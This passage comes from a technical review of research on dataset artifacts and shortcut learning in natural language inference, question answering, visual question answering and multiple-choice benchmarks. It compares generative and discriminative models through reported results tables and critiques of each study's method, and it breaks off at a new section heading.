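They treat the last term as a constant, which leaves an ordinary classifier with a penalty for how well a second classifier can predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The second classifier is trained to detect the artifacts. Reversing the sign of its gradients before they reach the shared representation of the hypothesis removes the artifacts it detects from that representation.

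On the toy task, the ordinary classifier relied on "c" and scored 50% once the letter was gone. With a strong enough penalty, the new method scored 100%. The results on real data were much weaker. Belinkov and colleagues trained on SNLI and tested on 12 other sets. The method beat the ordinary classifier on nine of them, mostly by less than two points, but scored 1.1 points lower on average on SNLI itself. The gains are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the settings for each test set using development data from the same source.

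One of the 12 was SNLI's hard set, which contains only the test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The method should have helped most there, but it lowered the score by 1.8 points. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the hard set may still contain artifacts.

### The proof and its assumptions

Asael and colleagues, who include Belinkov, trained a model that really does generate the premise. Their argument covers any input that divides into a biased part B and a remainder R. The model learns p(R|y,B), and the designer chooses p(y|B). To find out what B alone reveals about the label, they average the model's predictions over all possible remainders:

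Σ_R p(y|R,B) × p(R|B) = Σ_R p(R|y,B) × p(y|B) = p(y|B).

The first step is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of all remainders add up to 1. If the designer makes p(y|B) uniform, the biased part on its own favours no label. For a discriminative model, the average could be anything.

The designer only has to know which part of the input contains the artifact. For example, a designer who suspects the hypothesis does not need a list of words such as "not". The proof does not cover artifacts in the premise or in the relation between premise and hypothesis, and the model can still learn those.

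The proof also makes a less obvious assumption, that p(R|B) is the model's own distribution, obtained by adding up p(R|y,B) × p(y|B) over the labels. The average is therefore over premises the model would generate, which may differ from those people write. Suppose that for hypotheses containing "not", the model gives every sensible premise a very low probability under "entailment" and puts the remaining probability on nonsense. The proof still holds, because the nonsense premises balance the average. But people don't write nonsense premises, so on real examples the model would almost never choose "entailment" when the hypothesis contains "not". The model can therefore be called "provably unbiased" on real examples only if it models real premises well.

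### Tests with artificial and natural artifacts

Asael and colleagues used BERT and BART, a pretrained network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the hypothesis with a label token in front, and the decoder predicts the premise word by word. At test time, they tried all three labels and chose the one that made the premise most probable.

The researchers first added an artifact to MNLI by placing a marker at the start of each hypothesis. With probability p the marker was the true label, and otherwise it was one of the three labels chosen at random. They then tested on hard examples without the marker. The discriminative model's accuracy fell as p rose, and at high values of p it was lower than the generative model's, which stayed about the same. This is the clearest evidence that the method works, because the researchers controlled the artifact's strength and knew where it was.

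The next table shows accuracy with the artifacts already in the hypotheses. All the models use BART, and the hard sets contain examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Model | SNLI | SNLI hard | MNLI | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 70.4 | 31.6 | 57.9 | 37.8 |
| Discriminative | 90.8 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Generative, learned prior | 84.4 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 60.8 |
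| Generative, uniform prior | 70.8 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Generative, fine-tuned | 86.3 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 76.5 |

The discriminative model loses 9.7 points on SNLI's hard set and 6.8 on MNLI's. The generative model with a uniform prior loses nothing on SNLI and 0.1 points on MNLI. Its predictions are almost uncorrelated with those of the hypothesis-only classifier (−0.03 on SNLI, compared with 0.27 for the discriminative model).

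But a model that guessed at random would pass both of these tests, and the generative model's main problem is accuracy. On SNLI, it scores about the same as a classifier that is given only the hypothesis, even though it is given both sentences. Even on the hard sets, where the shortcut fails and removing the artifact was meant to help, it is 7.9 and 14.7 points behind the discriminative model.

The row with the learned prior is important for Lewis and Fan's argument because it shows the effect of the prior alone. That model trains on the same generative task as the uniform-prior model and differs only in keeping an estimate of p(y|H). It loses 17.1 points on SNLI's hard set, more than the discriminative model does. The generator supplies only weak evidence from the premise, so the prior often determines the label. Here at least, generating the premise is not enough to resist the artifact,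 and the resistance comes from the uniform prior.

Asael and colleagues also treated word overlap as an artifact, because hypotheses that share many words with the premise tend to be entailed. They joined the two sentences, masked every word that did not occur in both, and trained the model to restore the full text from the label and the remaining words. The generative model scored 63.7% on MNLI's development data and 65.6% on the examples in it that an overlap-only model got wrong. The discriminative model scored 86.4% and 79.7%, respectively.

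The generative model did worse on HANS, a test set in which nearly every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. It scored 50.7%, 57.7% and 53.2% on the three parts of HANS, while a hypothesis-only model scored between 48% and 51%. The discriminative model scored 80.7%, 55.5% and 66.3%. Asael and colleagues suspect that the inputs were too unfamiliar. The text the generator received in training was usually almost all masks, while the text it received in HANS had almost none. A model can avoid an artifact on data like its training data and still fail when the part of the input it conditions on changes.

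### Why premises are hard to generate

When Asael and colleagues had the model generate premises, it produced, for several unrelated hypotheses, nearly the same sentence about a woman in a blue shirt sitting on a bench. The generated premises had little in common with the real ones and varied less from one another than the real ones did.

Most of a premise has nothing to do with the label. When people highlighted the words that explained each label in one dataset, they marked fewer than 21% of the words in the premise on average. Knowing the label can remove at most 1.1 of the roughly 45 nats of uncertainty in a 15-word premise, so Fetaya and colleagues' objection to generative image classifiers applies here too.

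Larger models reduced this problem but did not solve it. Asael and colleagues tested T5, a family of encoder–decoder networks, at sizes up to 11 billion parameters. When they trained only a few input vectors, the generative version of the largest model scored 79.9% on SNLI and 79.7% on the hard set, while the discriminative version scored 92.9% and 85.5%. The generative version trailed by 5.8 points on the hard set, compared with 7.9 for BART.

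### The artifact returns with fine-tuning

To raise accuracy, Asael and colleagues added Lewis and Fan's discriminative fine-tuning, replacing the question with the remainder R and the answer prior with p(y|B). The choice of p(y|B) in the fine-tuning loss mattered a great deal. The table shows BART's accuracy on SNLI's development set, where "learned" means a hypothesis-only classifier.

| Generative training | Prior in fine-tuning | Prior at test | Ordinary | Hard | Drop |
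|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No fine-tuning | Uniform | 71.1 | 72.7 | −1.5 |
| Yes | Uniform | Uniform | 90.3 | 77.2 | 13.2 |
| Yes | Learned | Learned | 90.1 | 75.5 | 14.5 |
| Yes | Learned | Uniform | 87.1 | 80.6 | 6.6 |
| No | Learned | Uniform | 87.1 | 80.5 | 6.6 |
| Discriminative model | – | – | 91.5 | 79.6 | 11.9 |

With a uniform prior in both stages, the drop is larger than the discriminative model's. The proof still applies, because the model's probabilities for the premises add up to 1 and its prior is uniform, but the model is heavily biased on real premises. Fine-tuning rewards predicting the right label, and the hypothesis helps to predict it. Because the prior is fixed, only the generator can store this information.

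When fine-tuning uses a learned prior, the prior accounts for the artifact, so training puts less pressure on the generator to learn it. The researchers then test with a uniform prior, and this combination halves the drop. GQA used a learned prior in both fine-tuning and testing, which is the combination with the largest drop here. However, the one-sided patterns in GQA's prior come from the paragraph.

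The fifth row is evidence against the generative explanation, because skipping generative training gave nearly the same accuracy and the same drop. Asael and colleagues report that this version was less stable and did worse on the test sets, so generative training may still help a little. But most of the improvement seems to come from learning the artifact separately and then leaving it out, which a discriminative method can also do.

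The fine-tuned model beat discriminative BART by 1.2 points on SNLI's hard test set but trailed it by 2.4 points on MNLI's, so the claim that it matches or surpasses the discriminative baselines on the hard sets holds only for SNLI. Asael and colleagues also list earlier discriminative methods designed to reduce bias. One scored 83.0% on SNLI's hard set and another scored 79.8% on MNLI's, both higher than the fine-tuned generative model's scores.

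### GenNLI generates the other sentence

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020) made the opposite choice in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*. Their model, GenNLI, learns p(H|P,y), the probability of the hypothesis given the premise and the label. It is an LSTM encoder and decoder with attention and a copying mechanism, and it gives all labels the same prior.

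The crowdworkers who wrote SNLI received a premise and a label and wrote a hypothesis. GenNLI generates the hypothesis from the same inputs, so it learns to imitate the crowdworkers' habits. If they often wrote "not" for contradictions, "not" becomes more probable under "contradiction" and counts as evidence for that label. A uniform prior over labels cannot remove this artifact, because it is in the text the model generates.

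Generating the hypothesis was more accurate than generating the premise, scoring 82.2% against 77.1% on SNLI and 62.6% against 59.7% on RTE, a smaller inference dataset. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from following the annotators' procedure, and that an entailed hypothesis is easier to produce because it usually leaves information out. Some of the advantage on SNLI may come from the artifacts, which help on an ordinary test set. Testing both versions on the hard set would show how much of the advantage is due to them.

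### A fine-tuning loss that does not saturate

GenNLI also trains in two stages, and Ding and colleagues compared six losses for the second. The log loss is the one Lewis and Fan used:

−log p(H|P,y) + log Σ_y′ p(H|P,y′).

The new one, which they call the infinilog loss, leaves the right label out of the sum:

−log p(H|P,y) + log Σ_{y′≠y} p(H|P,y′).

If p is the probability the model gives the right label, the log loss is −log p and the infinilog loss is −log [p/(1 − p)]. At p = 0.99, the log loss is close to its minimum of zero, while the infinilog loss is −4.6 and keeps falling as p rises. The gradient of the infinilog loss with respect to the right label's score is −1 at every value of p. Because this loss has no lower limit, training keeps widening the gap between the right label's score and the others on every example.

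The infinilog loss removes the saturation that Lewis and Fan blame for shortcuts, but it may not discourage shortcuts, because a model can keep lowering the loss by giving the same shortcut more and more weight. The losses that Puli and colleagues recommend do nearly the opposite by discouraging large margins.

Fine-tuning improved accuracy modestly. With all of SNLI, GenNLI scored 79.1% without fine-tuning, 80.7% with the log loss and 82.2% with infinilog. With less data, the best loss was usually softmax-margin, a version of the log loss that requires the right label to outscore the others by a margin.

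### What GenNLI is robust to

The table shows accuracy on SNLI for different numbers of training examples per label. InferSent and ESIM are discriminative models that start from the same pretrained word vectors as GenNLI, while BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained networks.

| Model | 100 | 500 | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenNLI | 50.6 | 60.6 | 82.2 |
| InferSent | 44.1 | 56.0 | 84.5 |
| ESIM | 46.7 | 58.2 | 87.6 |
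| BERT | 47.4 | 70.1 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa | 49.3 | 75.9 | 91.7 |

With 100 examples per label, GenNLI comes first, even though it has no large-scale pretraining. With 500, it is far behind BERT and RoBERTa, and with all the data it is last. Ng and Jordan's theory predicts this pattern.

GenNLI's lead over RoBERTa is less secure than it looks. The 50.6% score comes from softmax-margin, although Ding and colleagues state that they use infinilog unless they specify otherwise. Infinilog scored 50.0%, only 0.7 points above RoBERTa, and each score has a margin of error of about one point on a test set of 9,800 examples. Most of GenNLI's other results in this comparison also come from whichever of the six losses scored best. The advantage at 100 examples is clearer on MNLI, where GenNLI scored 47.7% with infinilog and RoBERTa scored 42.7%.

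To test label imbalance, Ding and colleagues kept only 10% of the training examples for one label. When that label was MNLI's "entailment", GenNLI fell from 67.5% to 60.8% and InferSent from 70.4% to 57.4%. RoBERTa fell only from 87.3% to 82.4%. When paraphrases were scarce in MRPC, a set of sentence pairs labeled as paraphrases or not, InferSent fell from 73.1% to 49.2% and GenNLI from 72.9% to 70.2%. GenNLI beat RoBERTa in only one such test, on RTE.

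As on CivilComments, part of the advantage may come from ignoring label frequencies, because the label that is scarce in training is still as common as before in the test data. Adding 2.3 nats to InferSent's score for that label would correct for the change and show whether generative training contributes anything more.

For label noise, they flipped a share of the training labels in two-label tasks. The table shows accuracy on MRPC.

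| Model | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenNLI | 72.9 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| InferSent | 73.1 | 61.7 | 40.6 |
| RoBERTa | 87.1 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

At 30%, GenNLI loses the least, although RoBERTa is still the most accurate. The last column, which Ding and colleagues cite as evidence of robustness, is hard to interpret. If half the labels in a two-label task are flipped at random, the labels carry no information about the sentences, so no method can learn the task from them. GenNLI's predictions still correlated positively with the true labels (0.21). This may be because the researchers chose settings on clean development data and, for MRPC and RTE, also reported results on that data.

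None of these tests concerns artifacts. Ding and colleagues report only in-distribution results and leave adversarial inference datasets to future work. The word "robust" in their title refers to scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data, and a model can perform well under all three conditions while still depending heavily on the wording of the hypothesis.

### Applying the idea to question answering

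The derivation also applies to question answering, but a uniform prior does not. In natural language inference, all three labels are possible for any hypothesis. In VQA, a uniform p(a|q) would give "yes" the same prior as "green" for a question about colour. The generator alone would then have to rule out "yes", although it has never trained on a picture paired with that question and answer. A better prior would be uniform over answers of the right type, or a flattened version of the learned prior, as in Lin and colleagues' correction with α below 1.

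Generating the context would also take a lot of computation. For a 100-word paragraph and 250 candidate answers, the model would have to predict 25,000 words, ten times as many as GQA predicts for a ten-word question. Most of the shortcuts that matter in SQuAD are also not in the question alone. For example, answers tend to appear near the question's words, and a model that generates the paragraph from the question and answer would learn this pattern too. Conditioning on the shared words, as Asael and colleagues did for overlap, might remove it, but the result on HANS is not encouraging.

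Images look more promising, because good generators already exist. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) describes how to use one as a classifier. The method adds noise to the image and has the model remove it given each candidate description. It then chooses the description with the smallest weighted error, assuming all descriptions are equally likely beforehand. For the dry lawn, the descriptions could be "The grass is green" and "The grass is brown".

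*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) reports that this method comes closer to the best discriminative models in ordinary classification and beats them at matching images to descriptions of how several things relate. *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (2023) found a diffusion model competitive with CLIP, a widely used discriminative model, on tests that included CLEVR images. Both studies match images with text and do not test question-only artifacts.

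No one appears to have published a question-answering model that learns p(c|q,a). *Cross-Modal Generative Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (2021) comes close, but it predicts an answer from the image and then a question from the image and answer, the same order as GQA. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) uses a discriminative version of the idea, training a question-answering model against a question-only one, much as Belinkov and colleagues did with hypotheses.

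*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* introduced a suitable test, VQA-CP, which divides the VQA data so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. Researchers could use it to compare a diffusion model that scores the image with a discriminative model that divides out p(a|q). The problem is still current, as *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) offers a new benchmark for how much vision-language models rely on the text of the question.

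For text, researchers could run a test with no new training by raising GQA's answer prior to a power between 0 and 1 when the model answers the questions from the biased SQuAD sets. This would show how much the prior still leads to wrong answers.

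## Models that generate the answer instead of the question

Many studies that compare "generative" with "discriminative" question answering compare models that write an answer with models that select one. Their results don't test Lewis and Fan's claim, which is about models that generate the question. For example, *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) concludes that generative models are in most cases more robust to changed data than discriminative ones. But its generative models write short answers to questions about images, so both kinds of model learn p(a|q,c).

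### What changes when a model writes its answer

The loss of a reader that generates answers has a term for each word of the answer but none for the words of the question. Suppose such a reader has learned to find the only producer in the Bond paragraph, and gives each word of "Michael G. Wilson" a probability of 0.99. Its loss is 0.03, so working out what Wilson denied could lower the loss by at most 0.03. An extractive reader that gives the correct start and end positions a probability of 0.99 each has a loss of 0.02. Once the shortcut works, neither reader can reduce its loss much further, so Lewis and Fan's argument gives no reason to expect either one to resist the shortcut better.

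The two readers can still generalise differently for other reasons. If Wilson's name occurs three times in a paragraph, an extractive reader may give each mention a probability of 0.2 and give another producer's single mention 0.4. It then picks the other producer, although Wilson is more probable, with a total of 0.6. An answer-generating reader can give the whole 0.6 to one string. It can also write words that are not in the paragraph, which lets it rephrase an answer but also means it can misspell a name.

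An answer-generating reader can also reuse a decoder pretrained to write text, whereas an extractive reader needs a new output layer to predict answer positions.

### The same network with two kinds of output

In *Choose Your QA Model Wisely*, Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) ran a well-matched version of this comparison on MRQA, a benchmark of twelve span-extraction datasets. Six, including SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, are used for training and in-domain testing. The other six, which include text from biomedical articles, school textbooks and film plots, are used only for out-of-domain testing.

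In the closest comparison, both readers use the same pretrained encoder and decoder and differ only in their output. Each has 223 million parameters with T5-base and 406 million with BART-large. The table shows average F1 after training on one dataset or on all six together.

| Network and training data | In-domain, extracting | In-domain, writing | Out-of-domain, extracting | Out-of-domain, writing |
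|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, one dataset | 79.1 | 81.0 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| T5-base, all six | 79.9 | 81.2 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| BART-large, one dataset | 77.3 | 70.2 | 59.2 | 53.5 |
| BART-large, all six | 77.6 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 60.5 |

T5 scores 1.8 points higher out of domain when it generates the answer, but it also scores 1.9 points higher in domain, so the generative reader is more accurate without being clearly more robust. Training on all six datasets narrows its out-of-domain lead to 1.0 point.

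With BART, the generative reader scores 5.7 points below the extractive reader out of domain after training on one dataset. It had not learned the task well even in domain, scoring 78.8 on SQuAD compared with 92.5 for the extractive reader. Training on all six datasets raises the generative reader's in-domain average by 8.3 points, which puts it ahead of the extractive reader in domain, but it still trails by 2.1 points out of domain. This smaller gap is better evidence of a robustness problem because low in-domain accuracy no longer explains it.

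BART's results also depend heavily on details of training. When Luo and colleagues left out the labels "question:" and "context:" from the input, the generative version of BART fell from 78.9 to 58.0 F1 on SearchQA, while T5 lost less than half a point. They also used one learning rate and one random seed for every model, so tuning each model separately might have changed the comparison.

T5's advantage may come partly from its pretraining, which included SQuAD and other tasks as well as ordinary text. Its decoder had therefore already been trained to write answers, whereas its extractive output layer was new. Luo and colleagues note that T5 does no better than the other networks on SQuAD itself, but the earlier training could still help T5 more when it writes answers than when it extracts them.

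For the out-of-domain scores from training on one dataset, Luo and colleagues took the best result on each test set among six models, each trained on a different dataset. No single T5 model achieved the average of 61.8, and the best one, trained on NaturalQuestions, averaged 60.7.

### Long contexts and unusual letters

The T5 result can reverse when the model reads less of the context. When Luo and colleagues limited the input to 512 tokens at test time, the generative version scored 56.3 out of domain and the extractive version scored 57.1. With the full context, the generative version scored 61.8 and the extractive version 60.0. An extractive model divides a long text into several windows, so it processes all of the text at either setting. The generative model presumably loses whatever comes after the limit.

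Much of T5's advantage with full contexts comes from one dataset of school textbook lessons, where the generative version scores 4.6 points higher and contexts average 663 tokens. On biomedical articles and very short passages, the two versions differ by at most 0.6 points. Extractive readers may struggle to compare spans from different windows, as they did with spans from different paragraphs of whole Wikipedia articles. A generative model that reads the whole text at once doesn't need to make this comparison.

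Some out-of-domain errors are spelling errors. T5's vocabulary cannot represent certain accented letters, so the generative T5 reader turned "Katyń Museum" into "Katy Museum". On out-of-domain answers with rare characters, it scored 59.3, compared with 85.2 for the extractive T5 reader. Such answers make up 2% of the data but account for about half a point of the overall difference, or roughly a quarter of it. The spelling errors, like the windows, are unrelated to dataset artifacts.

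### How the verdict came to favour extraction

Luo and colleagues conclude that extractive readers generalise better out of domain, although the generative version of T5-base beats both of its extractive versions. They base this conclusion on a second set of comparisons, across different networks whose total sizes they tried to keep similar.

| Reader | Parameters (millions) | Out-of-domain F1, one dataset | Out-of-domain F1, all six |
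|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base encoder, extracting | 110 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| T5-base, writing | 223 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| T5-large encoder, extracting | 335 | 64.5 | 66.8 |
| BART-large encoder, extracting | 204 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
| BART-large, writing | 406 | 53.5 | 60.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, extracting | 354 | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| ELECTRA-large, extracting | 334 | 60.2 | 63.8 |

The best extractive reader uses the encoder of T5-large, while the generative reader it is compared with uses all of T5-base and has a third fewer parameters. Luo and colleagues left out a generative version of T5-large because its 737 million parameters would have made it much larger than the other models. The T5 comparison therefore can't show whether the difference comes from the type of output or the size of the encoder. The BART comparison is stronger evidence for extraction, because the extractive reader performs better with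 half the parameters. However, the generative version of T5-base does about as well as RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two standard encoders for extraction, or slightly better.

The effect of generating the answer thus depends on the network, the training data and the length of the text. None of the twelve tests separates questions where a known shortcut works from questions where it fails, so even if one type of model had consistently scored higher, the results would not have shown which type of output discourages shortcuts.

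### Many models on one line

Awadalla and colleagues covered far more models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the in-distribution test and average F1 over 15 other datasets as the out-of-distribution score. Among fully fine-tuned models, the SQuAD score closely predicted the out-of-distribution score. Encoders, decoders and encoder-decoder networks all fell on about the same line when fitted with a layer that predicts spans. Size was not strongly related to effective robustness, and two training methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, gave no noticeable benefit.

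Three groups were above the line:

- zero-shot models, which receive only the context and question;
- in-context models, which also receive one or four solved examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights;
- few-shot prompt-tuned models, whose existing weights training adjusts to write the answer, using 16 to 1,024 examples.

The best fully fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but their out-of-distribution scores were similar. Switching to the in-context model would therefore do little to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data, despite its greater effective robustness.

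All three groups write their answers, but they have also learned little or nothing from SQuAD, so they are weaker evidence for generative models than they seem. A model that has never trained on SQuAD's questions cannot have learned the dataset's artifacts from them, whatever form its answers take. SQuAD is not really in-distribution for such a model, so there is less reason to expect its accuracy to drop on other datasets. The GPT models also became less robust as they trained on more SQuAD examples, which suggests that specialisation matters more than the form of the output.

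Comparing models given the same number of examples removes some of this difference. Few-shot models that generated the answer were more robust than those that predicted a span, which stayed close to the trend line for fully fine-tuned models. A span predictor has to learn its output layer entirely from SQuAD, so it may depend more on where SQuAD's answers tend to be. But the most robust few-shot generative models were GPT models with over a billion parameters, larger than any of the other few-shot models, and Awadalla and colleagues could not tell whether size or architecture was responsible.

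It is less clear whether the benefit survives full fine-tuning. In one passage, Awadalla and colleagues describe prompt-tuned models in general as more robust than span predictors, but they list only the few-shot version as an exception to the common line.

The results also vary by dataset. On SearchQA, the only zero-shot or in-context models with extra robustness were the large ones, GPT-J and OPT-175B. The in-context experiments also cut each test passage to 200 tokens, although passages in SearchQA and TriviaQA average well over 700. Some correct answers to trivia questions may therefore have come from memorized facts, which would raise the out-of-distribution score without showing that the models used the passages better.

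### Writing answers about images

Agrawal and colleagues compared models that write answers to questions about images with models that choose answers from a fixed list. They made both versions from each of two pretrained networks, ViLBERT and ALBEF. They trained each version on each of four datasets separately and tested it on all four, which gave 12 pairs of different training and test sets for each network.

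The datasets were VQAv2, Visual Genome, VizWiz, and GQA, a set of compositional questions unrelated to Lewis and Fan's model of the same name. VQAv2 is the balanced version of VQA, and VizWiz contains questions that blind and visually impaired people asked about their own photographs.

All the models did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. The generative version of ALBEF scored 72.1% on VQAv2 after training on it, but between 33.4% and 50.3% after training on one of the other three datasets. In the same comparison on VizWiz, its accuracy fell from 47.1% to between 12.3% and 19.8%. Its smallest drop was 5.3 points, on Visual Genome after training on VQAv2.

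A classifier is at a disadvantage because it can only choose from a fixed list of answers. One trained on VQAv2 could score at most 43.6% on VizWiz and 65.1% on Visual Genome, even if it always chose the best available answer. This limit is unrelated to shortcuts, and it explains only part of the classifiers' errors, since every classifier scored at least 21.5 points below its limit.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore repeated the tests using only questions whose answers were common in both datasets. The next table shows how often the generative version did better on these questions. The drop is the difference in score between a model trained on the test dataset's training data and one trained on another dataset.

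| Network | Writing has the smaller drop | Writing is more accurate on the unfamiliar dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 6 of 12 pairs | 1 of 12 pairs |
| ALBEF | 7 of 12 pairs | 11 of 12 pairs |

In 13 of 24 comparisons, models dropped fewer points when they generated answers than when they classified, about what a coin toss would give. The individual differences can be large in either direction. ALBEF, trained on VizWiz and tested on VQAv2, dropped 35.0 points when it generated answers and 44.8 when it classified. ViLBERT, trained on VizWiz and tested on GQA, dropped 48.9 points when it generated answers and 36.5 when it classified.

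The last column shows a clearer difference between the two networks. For ALBEF, the two measures disagree mainly on VizWiz. The generative version is more accurate there when trained on VizWiz itself, so its accuracy can drop more when it is trained on another dataset. As with T5 and BART, the effect of generating the answer depends on the network.

Pretraining could explain part of this pattern. ALBEF's generative version has a six-layer decoder that starts from pretrained weights, while its classifier has a new two-layer output network. For ViLBERT, Agrawal and colleagues found training more stable when they used pretrained weights only in the encoder. So the generative versions of ALBEF and T5 start with more of what they need to produce an answer than the classifiers do. This explanation is only a guess from four networks, but it would also explain the results on VQA-CP.

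### A direct test of language shortcuts

This work's most direct test for artifacts uses VQA-CP, where the common answers differ between training and testing. The table shows ALBEF's accuracy without joint pretraining on images and text, and with pretraining on 14 million images.

| Version of ALBEF | Pretraining images | VQAv2 (%) | VQA-CP (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | None | 64.0 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
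| Writing | None | 61.4 | 36.6 | 24.8 |
| Classifying | 14 million | 70.3 | 45.2 | 25.1 |
| Writing | 14 million | 72.1 | 49.6 | 22.5 |

Generating the answer makes the drop in accuracy slightly larger without this pretraining and 2.6 points smaller with it. Even with this pretraining, the model still loses almost a third of its accuracy. Generating the answer evidently does not prevent a model from learning which answers usually follow which questions.

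CF-VQA, an older discriminative method that explicitly corrects for language bias, falls only 9.9 points, from 63.5% to 53.6% on VQA-CP. (The two scores appear to be reversed in Agrawal and colleagues' table.) CF-VQA beats the best version of ALBEF on VQA-CP by 4.0 points, although it uses neither a transformer nor pretraining on images and text. As in natural language inference, modelling the artifact and removing its effect worked better here than changing how the model gives its answer.

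### When the scoring rule favours one side

Automatic scoring can mark some of an answer-generating model's correct answers wrong. The usual metrics for these datasets compare strings, so a model that answers "helmet" gets no credit if the reference is "helmets". A classifier is more likely to use the expected form because its list of answers comes from the dataset.

Agrawal and colleagues had five people judge each ViLBERT answer, for up to 10,000 questions per test set, and counted an answer as right if at least four accepted it. Accuracy was up to 33.5 points higher than under automatic scoring. The generative version gained more than the classifier and finished ahead of it on every test set, although its automatic score had usually been lower.

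The human evaluation also has weaknesses. The raters split three to two on 32% of the questions, and the scoring rule counts those answers as wrong. The classifier they judged came from the original ViLBERT code, while the generative version came from the researchers' own reimplementation. Still, the reversal shows that a small difference in automatic accuracy between generative and discriminative models is weak evidence of which one understands the question better.

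On span-extraction datasets, an answer-generating reader can likewise lose EM and F1 points for a correct paraphrase.

### Choosing an option without the question

Large language models usually write their answers too, but on many benchmarks they answer with the letter of an option. Researchers look for artifacts in these benchmarks by removing the question, much as Goyal and colleagues removed the image in their baseline.

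*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2, all open models, by giving them only the answer options, without the questions. Each prompt included between 5 and 25 solved examples in the same format. The tests were ARC (science questions), MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and HellaSwag, all with four options.

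In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models scored significantly above a baseline that always picks the most common letter. The largest gain was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it chose the right ending 58.5% of the time without seeing the beginning. Larger models tended to do better.

HellaSwag has a likely artifact, because people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model can therefore pick the ending that sounds human. Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations to find out what else might be happening.

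One possibility was that the models had memorised the test. The researchers gave them each question with four copies of the right answer, with four blank options, or with no options, and asked for the letter of the correct answer. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and scores exceeded the baseline only once, by a small margin. This rules out simple memorisation of the letters, but a model could still remember an answer's wording.

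Another explanation was that some options look right or wrong on their own, perhaps because they contain a word like "always". To test this, the models judged each option separately as true or false. A model that accepted two options, one of them correct, received half a mark, since it would have to guess between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they seem to have been comparing the options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time, which is consistent with an artifact in the style of the endings.

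The last explanation was that the models infer the missing question. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as choosing directly from the options. Models did better with their own question than with a random question from the test in 11 of 12 cases.

For LLaMA-2 on ARC, they examined 50 cases in which this procedure led to the right answer. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the inferred question. Of those 43 questions, 18 (42%) had the same meaning as the original, though none used identical words. In 50 cases with a wrong answer, the inferred question never matched the original.

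The sample is small, so the 42% has a margin of error of about 15 points. The result also shows only that the model can infer a question when told to. If the model also inferred the question when choosing an answer directly, the two methods should succeed on the same items. They agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Inferred questions that did not match the original were of little use. A person who answered them using a search engine scored 29.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Balepur and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions were still relevant, but with at most 100 cases, the difference of about four points could easily be due to chance.

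### Whether this is an artifact or an inference

The distinction is less sharp than it sounds. If c is the set of options, the accuracy without the question depends on how well the model estimates the answer prior p(a|c). The rules of probability give

p(a|c) = Σ_q p(q|c) × p(a|q,c),

where the sum runs over every question that could go with these options. Guessing the likely questions and answering them is therefore one way to calculate the prior. Learning which kinds of options tend to be right is another, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

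For example, suppose the options are Mars, Venus, Jupiter and the Moon. A model may infer that the question is "Which of these is not a planet?" and choose the Moon. This works if test writers often include one item that differs from the rest, but it fails if the question is "Which of these is the largest?", because the answer is then Jupiter. Choosing the odd one out depends on how people write tests, so it is a shortcut by the definition used here, even though it takes inference and some knowledge of astronomy.

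Some multiple-choice questions can be answered from the options alone. If three statements about whales are false and one is true, a model that knows about whales can pick the true one. The model is using facts about whales, not a dataset artifact, so the question is a fair test of knowledge, though a badly designed test of reading.

Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that models can answer without the question for more than one reason. HellaSwag probably contains a stylistic artifact, and LLaMA-2 can sometimes reconstruct the question on ARC, but the results don't show how much each contributes. They also don't show that models ignore the question when they have it, and all the models did better on ARC and MMLU with the question than without it. A model's accuracy without the question may therefore overstate how much it relies on these other methods when it has the question.

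Newer models that reason at length before answering raise the same issue. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave GPT-5 Mini only the options and set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Higher effort made the written reasoning longer but raised accuracy only slightly. If the model were gradually working out the missing question, more effort would probably have raised accuracy more.

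The written reasoning may contain clues to the strategy. The paper reports three checks on it:

- The models usually kept the same answer after they began writing out their reasoning.
- GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time.
- When the researchers planted cues, such as duplicate options, the reasoning mentioned them.

These checks show that the reasoning fits the answer, but a model could choose an option first and then write a reason for it. The paper therefore treats the reasoning as "soft evidence" of how a model might succeed.

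### Removing the options

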